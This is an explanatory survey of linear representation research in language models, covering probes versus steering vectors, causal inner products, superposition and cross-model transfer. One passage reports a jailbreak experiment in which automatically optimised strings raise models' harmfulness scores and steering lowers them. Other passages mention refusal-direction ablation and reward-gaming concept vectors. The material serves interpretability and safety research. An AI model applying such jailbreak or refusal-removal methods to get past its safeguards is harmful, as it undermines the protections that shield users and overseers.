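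A failed linear probe is therefore compatible with all four shapes. Researchers need a nonlinear probe or a change in the model's behaviour to tell the shapes apart. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) includes nonlinear probes in its evaluation for this reason. It also warns that a linear score can still have an AUROC different from 0.5, because equal averages do not guarantee a random ranking.

### Three claims about directions, and the inner product that joins them

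The direction row of the table combines several claims that researchers often make separately. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, study how they are related at the last step of a language model, where the probability of the next word y after a text x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Here λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is a vector that the model stores for each word in its vocabulary. They define a binary concept W by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For gender, "king" and "queen" are one pair and "man" and "woman" another. The three claims are:

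- Subspace: the difference γ("queen") − γ("king") points the same way as γ("woman") − γ("man"), and so on for every pair. Call this shared direction γ_W.
- Measurement: a linear probe on λ(x) can read the concept.
- Intervention: adding some vector λ_W to λ(x) changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

Measurement follows from the subspace claim. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")). By the subspace claim, this is a positive multiple of λ·γ_W, so γ_W can serve as the probe's weights.

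Intervention generally needs a different vector. Gender and language can vary independently, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, and Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. A vector that makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", without affecting "roi" relative to "king", must satisfy

λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0,

where Z is the language. If γ_W = (1, 0) and γ_Z = (1, 1), then λ_W points along (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the probe for the same concept. The numbers are those of "cat" and "happy" with the roles of probe and displacement exchanged.

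To connect the claims, they replace the dot product of word vectors with a causal inner product, γᵀMγ′, where the matrix M makes every two causally separable concepts perpendicular. They prove that λ_W = Mγ_W if there are enough causally separable concepts to span the space. In the example, M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying M by gender's vector, (1, 0), gives its steering vector, (1, −1), and the causal inner product of gender and language is (1, −1)·(1, 1) = 0. We can also use M to change coordinates so that each concept's probe and steering vector coincide.

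Finding M directly would require knowing many concepts. The paper instead assumes that causally separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so learning that a randomly chosen word is French gives no information about its gender. This assumption narrows the choice of M but leaves one free number per dimension, and the paper gives no principle for choosing these numbers. Setting them all to 1 gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors.

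In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the word pairs for 26 of 27 concepts shared a direction. Adding the gender vector computed with this M made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not change the likelihood of "King" relative to "king".

The first of the theory's two main conditions is that a concept must have counterfactual pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that truthfulness has no such word pairs and that one pair can fit several concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park and others, extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and represents categories as polytopes, which are regions with flat sides.

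Second, the proofs use the formula exp(λ·γ), which holds only at the last layer. Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers, and Lee and colleagues object when other papers cite the result to justify work on those layers.

If a model holds more concepts than it has dimensions, no choice of M makes them all perpendicular. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out, for example, that three independent concepts cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions.

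Near-perpendicular vectors are weak evidence for the theory, because two random directions in 4096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality and polytopes in this line of work appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. The successful interventions are better evidence, because we would not expect a random vector to change gender without also changing capitalisation.

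### Why a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object

Yao and colleagues explain why relating probes to steering vectors requires something like M. Suppose we describe every activation in new coordinates, h′ = Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a shift. A steering vector v is a difference between two activations, so t cancels and v becomes Av. For a probe to give each activation the same score as before, its weights w must become A^(−T)w, where A^(−T) is the inverse of A transposed, and its threshold must shift to offset t.

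For the earlier example of a tenfold stretch, with v = w = (1, 1) and A = diag(1, 10), this gives:

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | (1, 1) | (1, 10) |
| Probe weights | (1, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Rise in the probe's score after adding the steering vector | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Cosine of the angle between them | 1 | 0.198 |
| Angle | 0° | about 79° |

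The readout stays at 2 because it measures how much the intervention changes the probe's score, which can't depend on the coordinates we use for the activations. The angle does depend on them, so the cosine similarity between the probe and the intervention means little unless we agree on how to measure angles.

Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts probes into steering vectors consistently under every invertible change of coordinates sends every probe to zero. Take the probe (1, 0), which reads the first coordinate. Adding five times the first coordinate to the second leaves the probe unchanged, so its steering vector should stay the same too. But the vector (1, 0) becomes (1, 5), and only vectors of the form (0, y) are unchanged. Stretching the second coordinate also leaves the probe unchanged but changes each of those vectors unless y is zero.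 An inner product makes a nonzero conversion possible, but it is consistent only under changes of coordinates that preserve the inner product, or preserve it up to scale if only the steering vector's direction matters.

Under any such change, lines stay lines, flat subspaces stay flat, convex regions stay convex, and the weekday circle becomes an ellipse with the days still in order. Distances can change, however. After the tenfold stretch, Monday's nearest neighbours are Thursday and Friday. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve cosines, but the strength of a steering vector and the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder keep their values only if A preserves lengths.

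### One refusal vector, two uses

Yao and colleagues accept both of Arditi and colleagues' refusal experiments, one adding the vector and the other projecting it out. But they argue that neither experiment establishes the conclusion drawn from the two together, that there is a single refusal direction.

The formula for projection, h − (v·h)v, uses v in two ways. The first v reads the activation h, as a probe does, and the second is a displacement. Using the same numbers for both adds an assumption, because it is justified only if the ordinary dot product is the right inner product.

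The erasure formula in *LEACE* avoids that choice. With two classes, it simplifies to

h′ = h − (w·(h − μ))δ, where w = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

Here δ is the mean difference, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance of the activations. The formula measures the concept with the weights of linear discriminant analysis, w, and subtracts it along δ. If we change coordinates, w and δ transform differently, but the edit stays the same. This fits another result in *LEACE*, that the edit makes the smallest average squared change under every inner product at once.

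### What the framework settles and what it leaves to experiment

Yao and colleagues ask researchers to state the kind of object they claim to have found, the procedure that finds it, the conclusion, and the changes of coordinates under which the conclusion still holds. They call the last a group action because these changes form a mathematical group. Two results about different kinds of object can both be correct without supporting each other, unless an explicit rule connects the objects.

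Some changes of coordinates leave the function that a model computes unchanged. In basic attention, the model compares two sets of vectors, queries and keys, by their dot products. Multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every output the same, but it can change the angles between keys. Those angles are therefore not properties of the function. The usual rotary method of encoding word positions allows fewer such changes, but still enough to alter the angles. These changes do not affect the residual stream, so they do not rule out claims about angles there.

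One objection is that training produces one set of weights, so the angles in that model are facts about it. The paper accepts this but argues that researchers should show that such angles recur across training runs before drawing more general conclusions.

The framework doesn't determine which inner product, if any, matches the way a model uses its activations. It also doesn't predict whether the vector that detects a concept will produce that concept when added to the activations. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports vectors that detect a concept but suppress it when added.

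Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, propose a geometry that experiments can test. They call adding probe weights to an activation a "basic type mismatch" and measure distance by how much the model's output probabilities change. Their method, dual steering, takes small steps

Δλ = ε Cov(γ | λ)⁻¹w,

where ε sets the step size and the covariance now weights each word by its current probability. The formula resembles the one for the causal inner product, but the matrix changes with the text and again after every step. In practice they add a small multiple of the identity to the covariance matrix, because it is often impossible to invert when a few words have nearly all the probability.

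On Gemma-3-4B, ordinary and dual steering both produced the target concept, but dual steering disturbed unrelated outputs less. For some concepts, this advantage was smaller when the steering vector was the mean difference of the activations, which is already a displacement. The tests covered only the last layer, which leaves the intermediate layers, where researchers often steer, for future work.

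## How well does the single-direction picture hold in language models?

Researchers who say that language models represent concepts as directions may mean every concept or only some of them. Lee and colleagues adopt this distinction from Smith (2024), who split the linear representation hypothesis into two versions:

- Strong: networks represent all the features they use as directions.
- Weak: networks represent some of the features they use as directions.

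"Feature" is a looser word than "concept". It covers any property a network keeps track of, including properties that people have no name for.

### Why only the strong version can fail

A single counterexample refutes the strong version, and Lee and colleagues list several. Besides the weekday circle, they cite spirals that represent the numbers in two-digit additions and the elements of the periodic table, and a recurrent network that arranges token positions in onion-like layers. A defender could reply that a circle is two features, one for each axis of its plane, but then the day of the week would no longer count as a feature. The strong version can therefore be refuted only if people first agree on what a feature is.

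No counterexample can refute the weak version, which claims only that some concepts are represented as directions. If a concept turns out to be a spiral, a defender can say that the claim never covered it. Favourable results are also hard to generalise, because finding a direction for sentiment in one model is little evidence that truthfulness has a direction, or that sentiment will have one in a later model.

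The weak version is true as stated. The survey lists evidence that models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 linearly represent sentiment, latitude and longitude, the release dates of books, political leaning, refusal and sycophancy. It is less clear which concepts the weak version covers. Merullo and others partly answered this for relations between two things, such as a country and its capital. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, one matrix and one constant vector could turn the activation for the country into the activation for the capital. The same method failed for companies and their chief executives. In general, it worked for pairs that often occur together in the training data. A fixed matrix is more flexible than a fixed displacement, so even the successes don't show that "capital of" is a direction.

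How linear the representations look also depends on the layer, and nobody has explained why. Park and colleagues' theory, which uses a causal inner product, applies to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Most of the non-linear representations in the survey come from the last layer.

Lee and colleagues turn their demand for specific claims into a testable definition. For a given layer and set of data, a model represents a feature linearly if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

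E[ℓ(Wh + b, y)] ≤ ε,

where y is the feature's true value, ℓ measures the error and ε is the error we are willing to tolerate. Whether the model uses the representation is a separate claim, which requires an intervention on h that changes the output in the way a real change in the feature would.

A concept can satisfy the inequality, and so be easy to read, without being a single direction. For example, if W has seven rows, each holding one day's position on the weekday circle, the highest score always belongs to the nearest day, so the circle counts as linearly represented.

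Few papers run any such test. The survey counted 2 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. It classified nearly 40 papers as assuming the hypothesis to justify their methods, 11 as reporting supporting examples, 6 as reporting counterexamples and 2 as applying a statistical test. Lee and colleagues accept the findings of the papers that assume the hypothesis. But they argue that a result about one feature and layer can't justify a linear method for another, and that researchers who never try a non-linear alternative can't know whether it would have worked better.

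### How to fit more directions than dimensions

An activation with 4096 numbers has room for only 4096 perpendicular directions, and a language model probably represents more features than that. The usual explanation is superposition, which to most interpretability researchers means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Modell uses the word more broadly, for the assumption that the parts of an activation add up.

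Many more directions fit in a space if they can overlap slightly. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have a cosine outside the range from −c to c with probability at most 2 exp(−dc²/2). Applying this bound to every pair shows that roughly exp(dc²/4) random directions can have all their pairwise cosines inside that range. For d = 4096, that is about 28,000 directions when c = 0.1 and more than 10¹⁷ when c = 0.2.

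The price is interference. If the activation is h = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …, where z_i is the strength of feature i and v_i its direction, then reading feature j with its own direction gives

v_j·h = z_j + Σ z_i (v_i·v_j),

where the sum runs over all the other features. If k others are active at strength 1 and the directions are random, the error is typically about √(k/d). That is 0.1 for 40 active features and 0.5 for 1,000, so superposition works well only when few features are active at once. Random errors partly cancel, but errors with the same sign don't. Forty active features that each have a cosine of 0.1 with v_j shift its reading by 4. Steering causes interference as well, because adding αv_j changes the reading of every overlapping feature i by α(v_i·v_j).

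Lee and colleagues point out that the objection that random vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway also applies to a later test by Park and others. That test found that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is almost perpendicular to the vector for "animal", and contrasted this with random vectors. But if m is the unit vector for "mammal" and a random unit vector r replaces "animal", then m·r is close to 0, so (m − r)·r is close to −1 and the cosine is about −0.71. The contrast adds little because the random control would give this result whatever the model had learned.

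### A thousand directions from two million stories

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent support for directions. It covers 1,036 pairs of opposites that matter for AI safety, such as admitting and hiding an error, or pursuing a goal honestly and gaming the reward. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres, for about $500 in total. Matched stories share a premise and characters but express opposite sides. The researchers ran the stories through base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and took the mean difference between the two sides as the concept's vector.

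The vectors separated new stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of at least 0.993 even on a language, genre or story-writing model left out when computing them. With just eight stories per side, the median AUROC was still 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, even though two vectors from separate sets of eight had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. Vectors from two halves of the full set had a cosine above 0.99. Many quite different directions can therefore detect the same concept, so a high AUROC doesn't show that a particular direction is the one that represents it.

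Scherbakov and colleagues then searched 128,000 texts from real chats and another 128,000 from web pages. For each side of each pair, they kept the 128 highest-scoring texts, and another language model judged whether the highest-scoring passages expressed the concept. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in every model family, and about 90% of pairs had 64 or more. Around half of the texts they kept contained a confirmed passage. The vectors therefore find real examples, but nobody checked the lower-scoring texts, so we don't know how many examples the vectors miss.

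To test steering, the researchers used 24 neutral prompts for each of 1,035 concept pairs and scored the answers from 0 to 2 with criteria adapted from AxBench. At the best layer and strength, the average scores were 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. The two ends of a direction weren't equally usable in Qwen, where 47% of answers became repetitive at the highest strength when steered towards the second concept of a pair, compared with 17% towards the first. For Gemma, both figures were below 2%.

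An experiment on jailbreaks compared steering with safety-related concept vectors to steering with random vectors of the same length. The researchers added automatically optimised strings of characters to harmful requests, which raised Qwen's average harmfulness score to 0.527 on a scale from 0 to 1. The safety vectors lowered it to 0.079, and the random vectors lowered it to 0.377. In Llama, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201 with the safety vectors and to 0.332 with the random ones. Gemma's score was only 0.101 before steering and hardly changed. Steering in a random direction can disrupt a jailbreak, at least in Qwen, but the safety vectors lowered the score clearly further in both Qwen and Llama.

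With so many vectors, some might be duplicates. In Qwen, the vector for warmth versus coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy versus indifference, an angle of about 19 degrees. To test whether such neighbours really differ, Scherbakov and colleagues computed each vector twice, from separate halves of its stories, and used the disagreement between the halves to estimate the noise. For every concept in all three models, the distance to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise, so the warmth and empathy vectors differ by more than measurement error. They are still hard to use separately, because moving one unit along the warmth vector also moves 0.94 units along the empathy vector.

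The full set of vectors also overlaps heavily. In Qwen, just 4 perpendicular directions account for half of the squared length of all 1,036 vectors, and 46 account for 90%. The direction that accounts for the most, which the researchers call valence, runs roughly from good to bad and also separates five-star from one-star product reviews. The median cosine between the warmth vector and the others is 0.163, about ten times the typical size for random vectors in Qwen's 4096 dimensions, so these vectors are much less perpendicular than chance would make them. The study doesn't test superposition, because it has fewer vectors than the model has dimensions.

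Differences in vocabulary could also explain the good detection. In the English stories, simple word counts distinguished the two sides of a pair with a median AUROC of 0.986. But when the researchers replaced the 60 most distinctive words in each of ten pairs, eight of the ten vectors kept a cosine of at least 0.94 with the originals. The vectors therefore capture more than a few keywords, though they could still reflect a subtler difference in style that the replacements left intact.

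The study is also limited because every concept in it has only two values. Any two groups of stories have a mean difference, and a linear probe can succeed on a two-valued concept whichever of the four shapes the concept has. The study is strong evidence that directions are useful for a wide range of concepts, but weaker evidence that the concepts are directions.

### The best direction changes with the context

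If a concept were a single direction and the model responded to it the same way everywhere, the best direction for promoting the concept would not depend on the text. Shafran and Geva (2026) tested this in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* with 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured each concept's presence by the total probability of words that occurred in texts expressing the concept but not in neutral texts.

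Logits are a model's scores for possible next words before it converts them into probabilities. Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of the logits' derivatives at that activation. Shafran and Geva looked for the v that comes closest to raising the logits of a concept's words while keeping all others level, giving more weight to words that are already likely. They solved for v separately in eight neutral contexts per concept, at five depths.

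In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers they became more similar, and more similar than the directions for different concepts, but in most of the models their cosines stayed below 0.2. Low cosines might not count against the single-direction picture if several directions worked equally well, so Shafran and Geva also tested the best direction from one context in another. On average, it matched the concept's pattern less than a tenth as well as the second context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% as well in later layers.

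This is consistent with the successful steering of a thousand concepts. Suppose the best directions in many contexts all have a cosine of 0.2 with one another. Their average then has a cosine of √0.2, or about 0.45, with each of them. A fixed vector can therefore help in nearly every context while being far from the best choice in any. If the cosines vary, the same vector will work well in some contexts and have the opposite effect in others. Shafran and Geva found that adding a mean-difference vector could make the concept's words less likely where the vector was poorly aligned with the local best direction.

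Their result describes how the model responds to a push, not how it stores the concept. A concept could lie along one direction at every position while the later, non-linear layers respond to that direction differently in each context. The result therefore counts against the idea that one vector controls a concept equally well everywhere, but it doesn't show that the concept is curved. It also describes very small pushes, while researchers usually steer with large ones.

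Braun found that steering tended to be more reliable when the training pairs differed in similar directions (directional agreement) and when the two groups of examples were farther apart along the vector (separability). Braun also built vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat from seven kinds of prompt for each behaviour. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. This suggests that much of the unreliability comes from the behaviour rather than from a poorly estimated vector.

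Directional agreement is easy to interpret on the weekday circle. The seven steps from each day to the next add up to zero, so the mean difference for "one day later" is zero even though the model represents the days perfectly. How to interpret separability is less certain. According to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Bas and Novak found that separability did not consistently accompany successful steering.

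### Does a cylinder explain unstable steering?

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers a geometric explanation for why the same vector works on some inputs and fails on others. It keeps the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction but allows the directions to overlap. For a given input, let r be the current activation and r_c an activation that would produce a fluent answer expressing concept c. The paper takes the difference v_d = r_c − r as the axis of a cylinder and treats it as a sum of contributions from many concepts.

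Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The paper defines a plane using two directions from the perpendicular parts, one for the target concept and one that summarises the other concepts. A steering vector usually points partly along the axis and partly into this plane. Its angle within the plane, called the phase, is supposed to determine whether it falls in a sector that helps the concept emerge or one that suppresses it. The sectors differ between inputs because the axis and the mixture of concepts do.

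The derivation starts from the observation that the perpendicular parts cancel, which is true of any vectors that add up to v_d. For example, if v_d is (1, 0), the vectors (0.7, 0.5) and (0.3, −0.5) add up to it, and their perpendicular parts, 0.5 and −0.5, cancel whether or not the vectors represent concepts. The cancellation is therefore no evidence of a special structure around the input.

Overlap alone can't explain differences between inputs either. If a fixed set of weights w computes the concept's score, adding αv raises that score by αw·v for every input, however much the concepts overlap. The variation must come from something else, such as different starting scores or non-linear later layers. In the paper, it comes from the rule for sectors, under which a vector helps if its component for the target concept is larger than the components for all other concepts combined. The paper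 assumes this rule and doesn't derive it from the geometry.

Two theorems concern what we can predict. According to the first, the length of the steering vector's part in the plane is predictable from the length of its part perpendicular to the axis. But the plane has two dimensions and the perpendicular space has thousands, so a vector can have a long perpendicular part and nothing in the plane. According to the second, we can't reliably infer the helpful sector from v_d and the steering vector, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same v_d when there are more concepts than dimensions. This is correct if any mixture is possible, but if only a few concepts are active at once, there may be just one mixture that fits, as in the recovery results of Garg and colleagues. We can also use information beyond these two vectors, as Shafran and Geva did when they used the model's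 derivatives to compute how well a given vector promotes a concept in a given context.

The experiments cover 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. The researchers mapped the cylinder around an input by optimising steering vectors at 20 lengths and computing the principal components of the results. In Gemma, the first component explained 79% of the variance, and the first three together explained 95%. However, every optimisation began from a rescaled copy of v_d, so the set-up partly accounts for the single dominant line.

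The same experiment measured how position on the cylinder affects a loss that is low when the model is likely to produce the target answer. The average loss varied by 6.05 along the axis and by 0.51 between phases, compared with 1.59 and 0.07 for random directions. The phase therefore has a real effect, but it is about a twelfth as large as the effect of moving along the axis.

In another test, the researchers gradually removed the part of a steering vector perpendicular to the axis. The concept then appeared only at higher steering strengths, and the output stayed coherent for longer, as the hypothesis predicts. But removing part of a vector also shortens it, and a shorter vector would be expected to have both effects.

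Finally, the paper compared pairs of inputs with the same target concept. Inputs with similar axes did not need similar steering strengths to make the concept appear (the correlation was −0.034). The paper interprets this as a sign that the axis doesn't determine the helpful sector. But we would also see this result without any cylinder if the later layers respond differently to different inputs.

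## Why is the direction that best detects a concept not the one that best changes it?

Researchers who find a good probe for a concept often steer with the same vector, but this can fail even if the concept is a single direction and the model responds to it equally in every context. The probe has to separate the concept from everything else that varies in the activations, which can tilt it away from the direction in which activations with and without the concept differ.

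### How correlated noise tilts the detector

Suppose the activations with and without a concept form two Gaussian clouds of the same shape. Let Δμ be the mean difference, μ₁ − μ₀, and Σ the covariance within each class. Adding Δμ moves one cloud exactly onto the other. A probe with weights w works well if the average scores of the two classes are far apart compared with the spread of scores within each class, so its quality depends on the ratio

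d′ = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw).

For Gaussian clouds, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The weights of linear discriminant analysis, w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, maximise d′. They point along Δμ only if multiplying Δμ by Σ just rescales it.

For example, suppose Δμ = (1, 0) and both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within each class. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so on its own it carries no information about the concept. But it predicts much of the noise in the first coordinate, so subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first removes most of that noise without changing the gap between the classes.

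| | Mean difference | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (1, −0.9) |
| Gap between the average scores | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of scores within a class | 1 | 0.44 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Sideways movement per unit moved along Δμ | 0 | −0.9 |

The detector points 42 degrees away from the mean difference. Adding (1, −0.9) to the average activation without the concept moves it one unit towards the other class, but also 0.9 units sideways, against the usual correlation. When distance is adjusted for the shape of the cloud, about 88% of activations with the concept are closer to their average than this point is. The effect of the sideways movement depends on how later layers use the second coordinate.

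Brain researchers had the same problem with their classifiers' weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, point out that reading a mental state accurately is a different goal from finding where a brain function originates, which a surgeon needs to know when deciding where to remove tissue. They distinguish the filter, which extracts a signal, from the pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the measurements. Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data gives the pattern. In the example, multiplying (1, −0.9) by Σ gives (0.19, 0), which points along Δμ again.

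In language models, the noise may come from another concept, as in the example of "cat" and "happy". *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) points out that the mean difference can still recover the direction for truth in such a case, while logistic regression tilts away from it. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Li and others introduced the mean difference to shift activations towards truth, and Marks and Tegmark then turned it into a probe. This probe classified statements about as accurately as other probes and had more influence on the model's output.

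### Fourteen directions between the two ends

Comparisons of this kind usually test one trained probe against the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead tested a whole family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

each scaled to length 1. When λ is very large, the term λI swamps Σ and the result is Δμ. Smaller values correct more strongly for variation within the classes. Some λ is necessary because the researchers had fewer examples than dimensions, which leaves the estimated Σ without an inverse. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, and tested 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ as well as Δμ itself.

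The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer slightly before the middle. For truthfulness, the probes classified TruthfulQA answers as true or false. The steering effect was the change in the gap between the log-likelihoods of the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, the probes used 2,000 Yelp reviews. The steering effect was the change in the log-odds of positive words against negative ones when the prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was".

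A direction could do best in this comparison just by disturbing the model more, so Sadeghi and Becker measured each direction's side effect on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model's next-word probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. They then compared all the directions, each at the strength that produced the same small divergence.

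Detection worked best at λ = τ or 3τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. The contrast was clearest in Gemma, where the mean difference was almost useless as a probe (0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment) but still steered the model.

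The table gives steering effects as multiples of the effect of Δμ. The researchers chose the "best direction" on half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other half. "Matched" refers to a control experiment in which the probe and the steering used the same kind of text.

| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = τ, matched | Best direction | Best direction, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
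| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

For truthfulness, the best probe had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference, and no other direction clearly beat the mean difference. The largest gain over it was 9.6%, in Qwen, below the 10% threshold the researchers had set in advance.

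For sentiment, the results depended on the text used to fit the directions. Sadeghi and Becker initially used the first 120 words of each review, although their steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. With these directions, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference (0.99 to 1.11 times its effect), and directions between the two had 27 to 56% more effect than the mean difference. When they fitted the directions on the steering prompts instead, the advantage of the intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ also steered much worse, although with these shorter texts it was no longer the best detector.

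Matching the texts had the opposite effect on truthfulness in Gemma. The mean difference lost about two thirds of its steering effect, and the direction at λ = τ now steered 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference. The best steering directions, at 3τ to 10τ, were still closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were. So the best detectors and the best steering directions still differed in all six matched comparisons, but this doesn't mean that the mean difference always steers better than a probe.

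The separation also held across layers. The researchers repeated the experiment at ten depths, with six directions at each, and compared the directions statistically tied for best at detection with those tied for best at steering. The steering group lay further towards the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the two groups overlapped in four of those. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. With steering by rotation, the steering group also lay further towards the mean difference in the four combinations where rotation could produce the same side effect.

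Geometry explains much of the result. If only the part of a push along Δμ changed the behaviour, a direction's effect would depend on its cosine with Δμ and on how strong a push the limit on side effects allowed. At λ = τ, the directions had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and the limit allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as those along Δμ. For truthfulness, this predicts 0.38 times the effect of Δμ in Llama and 0.33 times in Qwen; the measured values were 0.21 and 0.25. Over all 14 directions, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was at least 0.91 in every combination. The prediction was too low throughout Gemma and for sentiment in the other two models, so the part of a push perpendicular to Δμ can also change the behaviour.

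The steering effects of the mean difference and the probe differed less for a third concept, whether the model could answer a factual question. On questions the models had answered wrongly and with uncertainty, steering along the mean difference towards "unknown" increased how often they said they didn't know by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering with the probe increased it by 32, 28 and 18 points. On questions they had answered wrongly but confidently, steering along the mean difference increased it by only 2 to 5 points.

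These results apply to probes computed from the formula, but most researchers train their probes. As Braun notes, logistic regression learns from all the training activations rather than just the two averages. In the Gaussian example, it would converge to Σ⁻¹Δμ with enough data, but with fewer examples than dimensions it can produce a different direction.

### A disagreement without a change of shape

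Every member of the family is a single direction, and the two-dimensional example assumes that the concept is exactly one direction too. A probe that detects a concept well but steers badly is therefore no evidence that the concept is curved or a region. For example, *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that a direction in a Gemma model captured whether earlier gains and losses were already settled or existed only on paper. The direction generalised to new prompts but did not reliably control the model's risky choices. The model may not use this information when it chooses, or the vector could be good for detecting the information but poor for changing it when added to the activations. Also steering with the mean difference would help to distinguish these explanations.

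A probe may also steer badly because it detects the concept poorly. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies models that give up their answers. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although the first score was statistically significant. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Steering failures with barely adequate probes are therefore suspect. But poor detection can't explain the results of Sadeghi and Becker, whose best detectors were excellent and whose mean difference in Gemma steered despite an AUROC of only 0.60.

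### Carrying both vectors into another model

If probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object, moving them to another model should require different methods. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models, using neutral text without concept labels. Following the rules for changing coordinates, they moved steering vectors from model A to model B with the map from A to B, and probes with the transpose of the map from B to A.

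The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference, and kept less than the probes did in 11 of 12 cases. This suggests that the models are more similar in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is modest. AUROC can't rise above 1, which makes good probes look more alike than they are. Measured by d′ instead, the probes kept 65 to 79%, and the mean differences kept less than the probes in 9 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, and all 12 cases come from the same three models.

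A direction works poorly when it is carried between models with the wrong rule. Probes kept at most 17% of their above-chance AUROC when they were carried into Gemma as if they were steering vectors. Gemma's mean difference steered the other models 62 to 81% as strongly as their own mean differences when it was carried as a steering vector, but had almost no effect or a slightly negative one when it was carried as a probe.

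### How to steer with a probe anyway

When a researcher has only a probe w, Park and colleagues' dual steering method can convert it into a displacement of the activation λ. The method takes small steps Δλ = ε Cov(γ | λ)⁻¹w. This formula comes from finding the activation that reaches a chosen probe score, w·λ = c, with the least change to the model's output.

If "least change" meant the shortest ordinary distance from the starting activation λ₀, the answer would be λ₀ + tw for some number t, which is plain addition of the probe. Park and colleagues use the KL divergence between the output probabilities before and after the change. Its gradient with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀), where φ(λ) is the average of all the word vectors γ(y), weighted by their current probabilities. At the minimum this gradient must be a multiple of w, so

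φ(λ) = φ(λ₀) + tw.

Dual steering therefore adds the probe w to the average word vector instead of to the activation λ. A small step Δλ in the activation changes the average word vector by Cov(γ | λ)Δλ, and setting this equal to εw gives the formula for the steps.

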